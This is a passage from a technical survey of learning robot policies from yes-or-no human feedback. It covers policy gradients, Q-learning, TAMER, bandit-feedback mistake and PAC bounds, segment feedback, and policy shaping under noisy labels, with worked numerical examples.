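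Theorems about sampled gradients in tasks with many steps often guarantee less. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) summarises research showing that about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than ε. A policy can have a small gradient and still be bad. In the one-step case with p = 0.001, the gradient's length is below 0.0015, but the robot is wrong 99.9% of the time.

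*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) gives explicit sample bounds for the value of the final policy. It replaces the softmax with other ways of turning scores into probabilities and pairs each with a matching bonus for randomness. For some of these pairs, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the problem's parameters, even when the goal is to maximize the original reward without the bonus.

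### When actions or states share parameters

A robot with a camera can't keep a separate table entry for every image, so it computes scores from features, and one parameter then affects many actions or states. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a single state. In one example, four actions have rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two numbers describe each action. The softmax gradient reaches the best action, although the plotted run has 8.5 million updates. Swapping the features of the second and third actions makes the learner get stuck on the second.

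The two cases differ because some setting of the parameters ranks the four actions correctly by reward in the first case, but none does in the second. The softmax gradient provably succeeds if the features allow the correct ranking and meet a further condition, even when they can't reproduce the rewards themselves. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this work to sampled rewards in one state. Under its assumptions about the features, the learner reaches the best action with probability 1 for a suitable constant step size.

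Match rewards make the one-state problem easier. The expected reward is the probability of choosing the right action. When scores are linear in the parameters, the logarithm of this probability is concave in the parameters, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. In the example where the learner got stuck, it would find the first action if that action earned 1 and the other three earned 0.

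This advantage disappears when several states share parameters, even with γ = 0. Suppose a robot has two moves in each of two cells. Its preference for the right move, the difference between the two moves' scores, is u in cell A and v − 2u in cell B. Setting u = 1 and v = 3 favours the right move in both cells, so the policy can represent the target. The robot starts with u = v = 0 and visits cell A ten times as often as cell B.

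The answers from cell A raise u, which lowers the preference for the right move in cell B. The probability of that move soon falls roughly as 1/t². The later "yes" answers from cell B then add up to a finite amount, and v never gets above 0.2. In the long run, the robot chooses the right move in cell A but the wrong one in cell B. Setting γ = 0 doesn't prevent this failure, although it does remove the look-ahead trap.

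Entropy bonuses may help here too. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves exponential convergence for some policies that share features. Its central inequality weakens when the features hardly vary in some direction among the actions the policy takes. As with tabular policies, the bonus also changes the policy the learner ends up with.

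### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the optimal action-values Q*(s, a) directly. After taking action a in state s, receiving the answer f and arriving in state s′, the learner updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (f + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)).

The last term is the value of the best-looking action b in the next state, so it is calculated as if the robot will behave well from then on, whatever it actually does next. The classical convergence theorem for Q-learning shows that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 under four conditions. Rewards are bounded, a table holds a separate entry for each action in each state, the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry shrink as described in the previous section.

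For general MDPs, known analyses of Q-learning give a sample count of order SK/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors, when the learner updates every entry in each round. In a match MDP, ε = ½ is accurate enough to identify the target. With that ε, S = 5, K = 3 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 600,000 samples before constants. Most of these samples are needed to average out the randomness in where each action leads.

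In a match MDP that never ends, this randomness doesn't matter if every estimate starts at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. After a "yes", the new information is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate stays at 10. After a "no", it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the estimate falls to 10 − α. The right action in every state therefore keeps its estimate of 10 forever, and the maximum over actions in every next state also stays at 10.

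A robot that always picks an action with the highest estimate never repeats a mistake. It makes at most K − 1 wrong moves in each state and S(K − 1) in total, or ten in the corridor. This holds for every γ below 1, every step size above 0 and up to 1, and any transition probabilities. The robot needs no deliberate exploration, because a wrong action's estimate is as high as the right action's until the wrong action gets a "no". With the 0/−1 coding, the same argument works if all estimates start at 0, and also covers tasks that end.

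The starting values are essential, because the look-ahead trap returns if all estimates start at 0. At the junction, the robot may try the cupboard first, where it soon learns to expect nearly 10. The estimate for the wrong exit then approaches 9, while the estimate for the correct exit is still 0 if the robot hasn't tried it. A robot that always picks the highest estimate never discovers the workshop. Random exploration would eventually solve this, but the robot would make more mistakes along the way.

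The bound of S(K − 1) also relies on truthful answers. One false "no" lowers the estimate of the right action, and the proof no longer works. The proof also doesn't cover learners that share parameters between states, for which Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee.

### TAMER

TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted response, is in effect Q-learning with γ = 0. With a table, its update is

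H(s, a) ← (1 − α) · H(s, a) + α · f,

where H(s, a) is the predicted answer. There is no look-ahead trap because the estimates for one state never affect those for another.

How fast this learns depends on the starting predictions, the value assigned to a "no", and how the robot breaks ties. Suppose all predictions start at 0 and a "no" also counts as 0. A "no" then leaves the prediction unchanged, whether the program skips such signals, as the original TAMER does, or learns from them. If the robot breaks ties at random, it finds the right action after an average of K − 1 mistakes and then sticks to it. If it breaks ties in a fixed order, it can repeat the same wrong action forever.

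Either of two changes prevents this. A "no" can count as −1, which the original program processes, or the predictions can start at 1 in a program that learns from zeros. One "no" then lowers a wrong action's prediction below those of untested actions, so the robot makes at most K − 1 mistakes per state. If it tries untested actions in random order, it makes half that many on average. With ten actions, the maximum is 9 mistakes and the average is 4.5.

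Knox and Stone's agents used features rather than a table in Tetris, which has too many possible boards to list. With features, a "no" about one board also changes the predictions for others. This can speed up learning if similar boards need similar moves, but the bound of K − 1 mistakes per state no longer holds.

The table below compares the methods when each state has its own entries, the process never ends and the answers are truthful.

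| Method | Further assumptions | Speed | Looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient, exact | Every state can be the starting state; small steps | Error of order 1/n, with a constant that can be enormous when γ is high | Yes, unless γ = 0 |
| Softmax gradient from answers | γ = 0; the robot keeps visiting every state | Mistakes in each state grow like the logarithm of the number of visits | No |
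| Q-learning, general theorem | The robot keeps trying every action in every state; shrinking steps | About SK/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples when every entry is updated in each round | Yes, unless γ = 0 |
| Q-learning, all estimates starting at 1/(1 − γ) | The robot always picks the highest estimate | At most S(K − 1) mistakes | Yes, but harmlessly |
| TAMER | A "no" lowers the prediction | At most S(K − 1) mistakes | No |

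## How many yes-or-no answers are needed?

With truthful answers, TAMER and Q-learning with high starting estimates make at most S(K − 1) wrong moves, because they rule out every action the person rejects. A robot can do this without estimating anything. It may need far fewer answers if it generalises from one state to another, and far more if the person judges only whole episodes.

### The elimination learner

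The simplest such robot, which we can call the elimination learner, keeps a list of refused actions for each state. If an action has already received a "yes" in the current state, the robot repeats it. Otherwise it tries an action that isn't on the list.

Each state has K − 1 wrong actions, so there are S(K − 1) wrong combinations of state and action. Each mismatch adds one of these to a list of combinations the robot never uses again, so it makes at most S(K − 1) mismatches, however long it runs. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the starting state, so the bound also holds if the floor is wet, the task ends, or someone keeps moving the robot between cells. Like Q-learning with high starting estimates, the robot needs no planned exploration.

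With ten actions, the robot identifies the right one after at most nine answers, because nine "no" answers leave only one possibility. If it tries the actions in random order, the right one is equally likely to be in any position, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + 9 + 9)/10 = 5.4 answers. With 100 actions, the average is about 50 answers. In either case, one demonstration would be enough.

No learner can do better on average without knowing more about the target. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2018) gives a lower bound of S(K − 1)/2 expected mistakes when every policy is possible. If someone picks the target at random, the right action in each state is equally likely to be the robot's first try, its last or any in between, whatever order it uses. The robot then makes (K − 1)/2 mistakes per state on average, or five in the whole corridor.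 An elimination learner that tries actions in a random order makes exactly this many mistakes on average for every target.

We can also work out a sample complexity. Suppose someone repeatedly places the robot in a randomly chosen cell and gives one answer. The robot tries actions in a fixed order and never abandons a correct one, so the set of cells in which it would choose wrongly can only shrink. If its error still exceeds ε after n answers, each of those answers had a chance above ε of being a "no". The expected number of refusals was then more than nε, although the total can't exceed M = S(K − 1). By a standard bound on the binomial distribution, this has probability at most δ once

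n ≥ max{ 2M, 8 ln(1/δ) } / ε.

*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses this formula for a wider family of problems. In the corridor, the formula gives a figure of 737 answers for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

### Learning across states

The elimination learner does not help a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Such a robot needs an assumption about how the right action varies between states. Suppose it has a finite list H of candidate policies that includes the target. Each step is then a classification problem in which the state is the object, the action is its label, and the feedback shows only whether the label is correct. Researchers call this bandit feedback.

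The robot can learn by taking a vote. It keeps every policy that agrees with all the answers so far and takes the action with the most votes. At least a share 1/K of the remaining policies must have voted for that action. If the person says "no", all of those policies drop out. The target never drops out, so after m mistakes

1 ≤ |H| · (1 − 1/K)^m, and therefore m ≤ K · ln|H|.

With ten actions and 1,000 candidate policies, the robot makes at most 65 mistakes, regardless of the number of states. If the person named the right action after every mistake, each mistake would eliminate at least half of the candidates, so the robot would make at most nine. For the corridor's full list of 243 policies, the voting bound is 13 mistakes, compared with ten for the elimination learner. A list of every policy gives the robot no information about the target, so voting helps only when the list is much shorter.

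A randomised learner can do better than simple voting. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) determines the best possible guarantees for the hardest lists of |H| candidates when there are K actions. The guarantee is of order K · (log(|H|/K) + 1) for a deterministic learner and K · log|H|/log K for a randomised one. With ten actions and 1,000 candidates, the randomised guarantee is 30, ignoring constant factors.

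The Littlestone dimension d is a better measure of difficulty than the length of the list, which is a poor measure when many candidates are nearly the same and no help when the list is infinite. d is the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when it sees the right label after every guess. Daniely and Halbertal prove that yes-or-no answers raise this number to at most 4dK ln K.

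Their algorithm starts with the whole class of candidates and later keeps a collection of smaller sets. It gives a set of dimension d the weight K^(2d). In any state, the set splits according to the actions that its members recommend, and at most one of the parts can still have dimension d. If the person refuses that part's action, at most K − 1 parts of lower dimension remain, and their combined weight is less than 1/K of the original. The robot chooses the action whose refusal would remove the most weight overall, so each refusal removes at least 1/(2K) of the total. The weight starts at K^(2d) and can't fall below 1 while the target is in one of the sets, so the robot makes at most 4dK ln K mistakes. Filmus and colleagues remove the factor ln K for randomised learners.

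Daniely and Halbertal apply their result to robots that score actions from features. Suppose the feature vector of each state has length at most 1, the weights have total size at most D, and the target's action always outscores the others by at least 1. Such a robot can learn with at most 2D² mistakes from full labels, and at most 8K ln K · D² from yes-or-no answers, where K is the number of actions. For D = 5 and ten actions, these limits are 50 and about 4,600. Neither depends on the number of features. If there are at least 25 features, the lower bound for yes-or-no answers is only about 112, so the number of mistakes needed may be much lower than 4,600. These bounds do not cover computing time.

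### Independent states and the bandit DS dimension

Now suppose that the states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and only the quality of the final policy matters. Researchers call this PAC (probably approximately correct) learning and measure it by sample complexity.

With full labels, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the Natarajan dimension d_N of the policy class. This is the largest number of states for which we can name two actions per state so that every way of choosing one of the two in each state matches some policy in the class. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) shows that learning the class takes about d_N/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors.

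The simplest way to use yes-or-no answers is to guess at random. On average, one guess in K receives a "yes", which reveals the right action, so the robot gets one labelled example for every K answers. This gives an upper bound of about K · d_N/ε answers, while the known lower bound was about d_N/ε. The gap had been open since 2011, until *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) closed it up to logarithmic factors.

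The bandit DS dimension, or BDS, replaces the Natarajan dimension with one that counts alternatives. It is defined using finite sets of policies, compared only by what they do in some chosen states. Two policies in a set are neighbours in a state if they differ there and agree in all the other chosen states. The set is a pseudo-box if every policy in it has at least N₁ neighbours in the first state, N₂ in the second, and so on, where each of these numbers is at least one. BDS is the largest total N₁ + N₂ + … for any pseudo-box in the class.

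In the corridor with all 243 policies, each policy has two neighbours in each of the five cells, so BDS = 10, the same as S(K − 1). The difference between BDS and the Natarajan dimension is clearer when the number of options varies between states. Suppose a robot has ten actions and 100 states. In 99 states, the target action is already known to be one of two, and in the last it could be any of the ten. If all combinations are possible, BDS = 99 + 9 = 108. The Natarajan dimension is 100, so the older bounds left a range from 100/ε to 1,000/ε, ignoring logarithms and constants.

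Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for classes they call non-trivial, on the order of BDS/ε answers are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. A non-trivial class must have a pseudo-box over at least two states that attains the BDS dimension. Their algorithm, ListCascade, gradually shortens a list of possible actions. With 16 actions, it works as follows.

1. Start with all 16 actions on every state's list.
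2. In each new state, choose an action at random from that state's list. If the answer is "yes", keep the state and action as a labelled example. Otherwise discard them. About one example in 16 survives.
3. Use the surviving examples to learn a rule that assigns at most seven possible actions to every state, including states the robot has not seen.
4. Repeat with the new lists. About one guess in seven now gets a "yes", and the next rule assigns at most three actions.
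5. Repeat until each list contains one action. These actions form the learned policy.

A rule can leave the right action off the list in some states, and later stages can't put it back. ListCascade therefore divides the permitted error ε among about log₂K stages. It also makes all lists in a stage the same length, so every example whose list contains the right action is equally likely to be kept. The kept examples are then a fair sample of the states where the right action is still on the list.

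The savings come from the later stages. When the lists have about L actions, each surviving example costs about L answers. The number of examples the rule needs is roughly d/ε, where d is the largest number of states in a pseudo-box with on the order of L neighbours in each state. Such a pseudo-box has a total of about L · d, which can't be much larger than BDS. Every stage therefore costs about BDS/ε answers, up to logarithmic factors. The full upper bound is of order

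( BDS · (log K)³ + K · log K · log(log K/δ) ) / ε.

The lower bound uses a distribution in which the difficult states rarely appear. One state of a pseudo-box has probability 1 − 16ε, and the other states share the remaining 16ε in proportion to their numbers of neighbours, which total N. If the robot gets at most N/(64ε) answers, it visits a state with N_i neighbours at most N_i/4 times on average, so at least half the time it visits that state no more than N_i/2 times. In that case, because at least N_i + 1 actions are equally likely to be correct, the robot's chance of finding the right one is at most 3/4, even with a final guess. Its average error is therefore at least 16ε × ½ × ¼ = 2ε.

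The constants in this argument are small, so for the corridor with ε = 5% it shows only that two answers are not enough, while the elimination learner's guarantee requires 737 answers. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows with the size of the problem, so it is little help in planning a short training session.

For some classes, the number of answers needed does not grow with 1/ε. Suppose the person wants the same action in every state, but the robot doesn't know which of the ten it is. Each answer tells the robot whether that action is right in every state, so it needs at most nine answers however small ε is. Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for classes like this one, where any two candidates disagree in every state. With R candidates, the robot needs ⌈(1 − δ)R⌉ − 1 answers, or 0 if that is negative. For ten actions and 90% confidence, this is eight.

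### What high confidence costs

In many learning problems, requiring confidence 1 − δ adds only about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises ln(1/δ) from about 3 to about 14. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether yes-or-no answers always allow a bound of order (BDS + ln(1/δ))/ε, and Zhang and colleagues show that they don't.

In the counterexample, the target policy belongs to one of n groups. Except in one special state, each action consists of a group and a binary digit, 0 or 1. The target always uses its own group, and n hidden binary digits determine which digit it uses in each state. If the robot tries "group 3, digit 0", a "yes" immediately identifies the group, but a "no" could mean either that the target belongs to another group or that it belongs to group 3 and uses digit 1 in that state. A "no" also doesn't help distinguish group 1 from group 2.

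The robot can guess at random until it gets a "yes". Outside the special state, each guess succeeds with probability 1/(2n), so about 2n · ln(1/δ) guesses reduce the chance of never getting a "yes" to at most δ. Alternatively, the robot can work through the groups one at a time. If the group it is testing is right, each "no" that contradicts its current prediction gives one equation about the hidden digits. About n such equations determine all the digits, and another "no" rules out the group. This method takes on the order of n² "no" answers. The states that matter may have a total probability of only order ε, and the robot would then wait about 1/ε rounds for each visit to one of them.

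Zhang and colleagues prove that no learner can beat the better of these two methods by more than a constant factor. For n ≥ 16 and divisible by four, the number of answers is of order

( n · min{n, ln(1/δ)} + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With n = 100, the bandit DS dimension is 199. At 99.9999% confidence, the formula gives about 1,400/ε answers, ignoring constant factors, while an additive bound would give about 213/ε. Another class has the same bandit DS dimension and the same number of possible actions per state, but in that class higher confidence adds to the number of answers instead of multiplying it. All its candidates agree in one common state, and a rare state determines which candidate is right. A formula based only on the bandit DS dimension and the number of actions therefore can't predict how many answers high confidence requires.

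### Asking about several actions at once

Match feedback requires many answers largely because the robot tests one action at a time. If the person can answer questions about groups, the robot can ask whether the right action is among the first five of ten, then keep dividing the group that contains it. This takes at most four answers instead of nine.

In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) extend the bandit DS dimension to such questions. Fully separating a set of actions requires one split fewer than the number of actions. They score a questioning plan by dividing its number of rounds by the share of these splits it achieves, and take the lowest score any plan can reach. For ten actions, three rounds of halving produce eight groups, which is seven of the nine splits, so the score is 3 × 9/7, or about 3.9. Asking about one action at a time gives a score of nine.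 The query dimension D is the sum of the lowest scores over the states of a suitable set of policies.

The number of answers needed is at least of order D/ε for non-trivial problems and at most of order D²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If the available questions can always split the remaining actions into two groups of similar size, the upper bound falls to D/ε, also up to logarithmic factors. With 100 unrestricted states and ten actions, D is about 390 if the robot can ask about any group of actions, and 900 if it can test only one action at a time. The robot can't ask about a group by acting, because taking an action tests only that action.

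### When the robot chooses its own states

PAC learning assumes that states are drawn independently, but in ordinary training a robot's next state depends on its last move. Mistake bounds for arbitrary sequences still apply, even if an opponent chooses each state after watching the robot's earlier moves, as long as one candidate policy gives all the right answers. They cover an MDP with a fixed target because the opponent could have chosen any sequence of states the MDP produces. The voting robot with 1,000 candidates therefore makes at most 65 mistakes in any MDP with ten actions.

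Some proofs for learners that make random choices assume that the opponent fixes the whole sequence of states in advance. That assumption fails in an MDP, because the robot's random moves affect where it goes next. Filmus and colleagues prove their upper bounds against an opponent who can react to earlier moves. They also show that in some problems such an opponent can force about K times as many mistakes as one who fixes the sequence in advance. Their example uses a more general kind of problem than one with a fixed list of policies, and they leave open whether the same gap can occur with a fixed list.

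A mistake bound also limits errors after training. Suppose the robot keeps its policy fixed during each episode and afterwards learns only from its first mistake, if it made one. Then at most M episodes can contain a mistake, where M is the mistake bound. If we pick one of the policies from the first N episodes at random and run it in a new episode with the same starting conditions, the chance that it makes any mistake is at most M/N. For the elimination learner in the corridor, this is 1% after 1,000 episodes. The length of the episodes doesn't matter, because the guarantee concerns the states that the policy visits.

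PAC bounds don't carry over so easily. For example, a robot might train in a 50-cell corridor, starting each episode in cell 1 and choosing moves at random for 100 steps. It would get past cell 25 in fewer than one episode in 100. A policy can be almost perfect on the training states and still be wrong in every cell from 30 to 50. The robot will reach those cells once it stops moving at random and walks steadily to the right.

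The person can restore independence by placing the robot in a randomly chosen state for each answer. The error bound then applies to the distribution of those states, which may differ from the states the final policy visits. Li and Zhang (*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, 2024) assume access to a "covering" distribution, which means that no policy they consider visits any state more than 1/σ times as often as the distribution samples it. A policy with error ε under that distribution has an error of at most ε/σ in the states it visits. If the person places the robot in each of the corridor's five cells equally often, 1/σ is at most 5, so a 1% error can grow to at most 5%. With 50 cells, it could grow to 50%.

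### When no candidate matches the target

The voting bound fails if the target isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can then eliminate every candidate. In this case, which researchers call agnostic learning, the robot can only try to do nearly as well as the best policy on the list.

For independent states, it can guess at random and estimate how often each candidate is right. This takes about K · log|H|/ε² answers. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, replace this with an upper bound of order

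(K⁹ + 1/ε²) · log(|H|/δ).

The method has two phases. In the first, the robot guesses at random, keeps the examples that get a "yes", and uses them to compute a probability for each candidate policy. In the second, it follows a policy drawn with these probabilities half the time, and guesses at random the other half. It divides each "yes" by the probability with which it chose that action, so rare successful guesses count for more. The weighted answers give an unbiased estimate of each candidate's success rate. The probabilities computed in the first phase keep the variance of these estimates from growing with K, which is possible because each state has only one right action.

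For very small ε, the number of actions therefore hardly matters, unlike when the target is on the list. But with ten actions, K⁹ is a billion, so ignoring constants, the new bound beats the simple one only when ε is below about 1 in 10,000.

If mistakes during training matter, the usual measure is regret, here the robot's mistakes beyond those of the best candidate on the same states. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that the best achievable regret over T steps is of order

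min{ |H| + √T, √(K · T · log|H|) },

up to logarithmic factors. With 100 actions, 50 candidates and 10,000 steps, the first expression is 150 and the second about 2,000. For short lists like this one, the term that grows with T is the same as with full labels, again up to logarithmic factors. For long lists, the factor √K is unavoidable. The upper bound allows the next state to depend on the robot's earlier moves.

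A robot can still have much higher regret if it chooses one candidate at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that for any episode length of three or more steps, there is an MDP, a deterministic target and a list of policies for which the regret of every such robot grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This holds even if the robot sees the target's action in every state it visits, so a robot that gets only yes-or-no answers can't do better.

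For example, suppose the robot starts each five-step episode at a junction and has only two candidate policies, "always left" and "always right". Moving left takes it to room A and moving right takes it to room B, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The target policy moves left at the junction, right in room A and left in room B. "Always left" matches the target at the junction, then makes four mistakes in room A. "Always right" makes one mistake at the junction and four more in room B. The robot therefore makes at least four mistakes per episode, whichever policy it chooses.

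Whichever policy the robot follows in an episode, the other would have made fewer mistakes in the same states. "Always right" would have made only one mistake in the states of an "always left" episode, at the junction, and "always left" would have made none in the states of an "always right" episode. In both cases the two policies' mistakes add up to five, so after N episodes one of the policies has a total of at most 2.5N. The robot has made at least 4N mistakes, so its regret is at least 1.5N. For episodes of L steps, the same calculation gives at least (L/2 − 1) · N. Li and Zhang's proof uses MDPs with the same gap: every policy on the list is wrong on at least (L − 1)/L of its own steps, while the best policy in hindsight is wrong on at most half.

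Their solution is to let the robot draw a new policy at every step. At the junction, suppose it follows "always left" with probability 5/8 and "always right" with probability 3/8 each time it moves. It then makes 2.5 mistakes per episode on average. Either policy would average the same number in the states the robot visits, so the robot's expected regret is zero. This explains why the result doesn't contradict the regret bound of Erez and colleagues. The robot in their setting can draw a new action at each step after the state is fixed, whereas if a robot commits to one policy, its first move reveals its later ones.

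Li and Zhang's framework, LOGGER, learns the mixing probabilities. The expected loss in a given set of states is linear in these probabilities, so standard online algorithms achieve regret of order √N over N episodes. LOGGER uses demonstrations or estimates of each action's cost. It could use yes-or-no answers instead if the robot stopped at a random step of each episode, tried one of the K actions at random and counted each "yes" as K. This would give unbiased estimates of how often each candidate is right, but they would be noisier, so the robot would need roughly K times as many episodes.

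The robot can have zero regret without having learned the target. At the junction, it still makes a mistake on half its steps, because no mixture of the two policies matches the target in both rooms. If the target is on the list, even a robot that commits to one policy per episode can limit its mistakes to |H| − 1 episodes. It can pick any candidate that agrees with all the answers so far, and every episode with a mistake then eliminates at least that candidate.

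### One answer for a whole episode

Answering at every step is tedious, so a person may prefer to watch the whole episode and say "yes" only if every action matched the target. Suppose the robot passes through five different states in a fixed order and chooses among ten actions in each. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible action sequences. Each "no" rules out only one, so the robot may get 99,999 "no" answers before it knows the right sequence, or about 50,000 on average if it tries the sequences in random order. If the person answers at every step instead, the elimination learner gets at most 5 × 9 = 45 "no" answers, and 22.5 on average.

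Dividing the episode into shorter segments removes most of the difference. If the person judges the first two steps together, then the next two, and then the last one, there are at most 99 + 99 + 9 = 207 refusals. If they judge the first three steps together and then the last two, the maximum is 999 + 99 = 1,098. In general, a segment of ℓ steps can lead to up to K^ℓ − 1 refusals, so each extra step in a segment multiplies that maximum by about K.

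One demonstration of the whole episode would be enough here, because the states always come in the same order. A count of the matching actions would also help a great deal. If the robot changes one action and the count rises from two to three, the new action must be right, even though two others are still wrong.

A different model of segment feedback assumes that the person reacts to the segment's total quality. Each step has a hidden reward, and the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−R)), where R is the total reward of the segment. A "yes" then doesn't mean that every action matched, and the same segment can receive different answers if it is shown twice. Results for this model therefore can't be assumed to hold for match feedback, even though both use yes-or-no answers.

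Longer segments require more answers in this model too, but here the reason is that their high total reward makes a "yes" almost certain with or without a mistake. Suppose a matching action is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. For one step, the probability of a "yes" is 73% after a match and 50% after a mismatch. For ten steps, it is 99.995% if all the actions match and 99.988% if one doesn't. For the difference between the two "yes" rates to be twice its standard error, the robot needs about 33 answers per version with one step, 760 with five and 110,000 with ten.

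Comparisons avoid this difficulty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person's choice between two segments depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If two segments pass through the same states and differ in one action, the shared rewards cancel, and the person prefers the better segment 73% of the time, however long the segments are. About 15 comparisons then give the same statistical precision. The robot must still produce two segments that differ in only one action, which is difficult when a single wrong move changes all the states that follow.

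## What happens when the human errs or stays silent?

If the human sometimes presses the wrong button, the best policy stays the same in a process that never ends, as long as the errors are equally common in every state. Even so, such errors cause the fastest learners to fail. If errors or silences are more common in some states than in others, a wrong policy can earn more reward than the target.

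### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability η, which is below ½ and doesn't depend on the state, the action or earlier answers. A matching action then gets a "yes" with probability 1 − η and a mismatch gets one with probability η, so the expected reward is

(1 − 2η) · I(s, a) + η.

In a process that never ends, the added η raises every policy's value by η/(1 − γ), and the factor 1 − 2η shrinks all differences in value by the same proportion. The target therefore stays optimal, but the gap between right and wrong actions falls from 1 to 1 − 2η. With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that gap is 0.6, the target's value is 8 instead of 10, and the value of a policy that never matches the target is 2 instead of 0.

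In tasks that end, errors undo the protection that the 0/−1 coding gave. Each correct move now earns an average reward of −η, because the person sometimes rejects it, so the robot can gain by finishing early. Suppose a corridor has six cells, and the run ends when the robot reaches the dock or falls down the stairwell. With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the five correct moves from cell 1 to the dock give an expected discounted return of −0.82, while falling down the stairs gives −0.8, which is slightly better for the robot.

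If the engineer knows η, a different coding fixes this. Counting a "yes" as η/(1 − 2η) and a "no" as −(1 − η)/(1 − 2η) makes the average 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. For η = 0.2, the two values are 1/3 and −4/3.

### Voting on each action

The elimination learner, which makes at most S(K − 1) mistakes when all answers are truthful, can fail after one wrong answer. A false "no" permanently removes the right action, and a false "yes" makes the robot repeat a wrong action forever. If each answer is wrong with probability η = 0.2, a corridor robot that tries its three moves in random order settles on the right move in any given cell about 65% of the time, and in all five cells about 12% of the time.

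The robot can instead take each action n times in each state and keep the one that gets a "yes" more than half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote on one action goes wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − η)²), so the robot needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − η)²)

answers to limit this probability to δ. For η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, n is 26. The inequality is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough. The cost rises steeply as η approaches ½, and the formula gives 231 answers for η = 0.4.

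These figures cover one action in one state. For 99% confidence that all 15 votes in the corridor are correct, the formula requires 41 answers per vote, or 615 in total. Collecting them would involve up to 410 wrong moves, compared with at most ten when the person never errs.

### Policy shaping

Collecting a fixed number of votes wastes answers when the first few already agree. Policy shaping avoids this by updating a probability after every label. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm called Advise, which assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability C. For each action in each state, Advise tracks Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

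The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrive, and then gets r "right" and w "wrong" labels. These labels have probability C^r (1 − C)^w if the action is good and (1 − C)^r C^w if it is bad. After cancelling the common factors, only Δ = r − w remains, and the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. Three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same result as thirteen "right" and ten "wrong".

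If exactly one action is right, as in match feedback, the labels on the other actions matter too. Griffith and colleagues' second formula then amounts to choosing each action with probability proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. Suppose in cell 2 the surpluses are 2 for moving right, 0 for waiting and −1 for moving left. With C = 0.8, the weights are 16, 1 and ¼, so the robot moves right about 93% of the time.

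The robot can also use the surplus to reach a verdict with fewer labels, on average, than the fixed vote needs. If it repeats an action until the action's surplus reaches 4 or −4, and labels are correct 80% of the time, it needs fewer than seven labels on average and reaches the wrong verdict about 0.4% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues argue briefly that enough feedback will lead to the optimal policy if C is not ½. We can prove this for a robot that chooses actions from the labels alone, when the labels are independent and correct with a fixed probability above ½.

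1. Each time the robot repeats a wrong action, that action's surplus tends to fall, so no wrong action can stay ahead forever.
2. The robot therefore keeps returning to the right action, whose surplus grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels it gets.
3. The probability of a wrong action then shrinks exponentially, so the total number of mistakes in each state is finite with probability 1.

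This total depends on chance and has no fixed upper limit. The robot doesn't need the person's exact accuracy, but the C it assumes must also be above ½.

The proof depends heavily on the human's errors being independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If three "right" labels all reflect a single judgment, they provide only as much evidence as one label, and the probability that the action is right should be 0.8, not 0.985. In that case, more answers from the same person make the robot more confident but no more accurate.

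In simulations, Griffith and colleagues combined Advise with a learner that also received the game's own rewards. They measured how much more reward each method earned over 300 games than a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. In a small version of Pac-Man with perfect labels at every step, Advise scored 0.77 and the best competing method scored 0.58. With perfect labels on only one step in ten, the scores were 0.21 and 0.16. When labels came at every step but only 55% were correct, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as having no feedback, while the best competing method scored −0.33. When labels came at half the steps and 80% were correct, Advise scored 0.13 and a competing method scored 0.25. Advise was given the true accuracy of the labels in these tests, which a robot with a human teacher would not have.

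Advise keeps separate counts for every state, so it can't generalise to new ones. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that treats the true quality of each action as a hidden cause of the noisy labels. They tested this method only in simulation.

### A test with 26 teachers

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with people. Their 26 volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the researchers had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games on each of two boards, using the game's rewards, these fixed labels and an assumed label accuracy of 70%.

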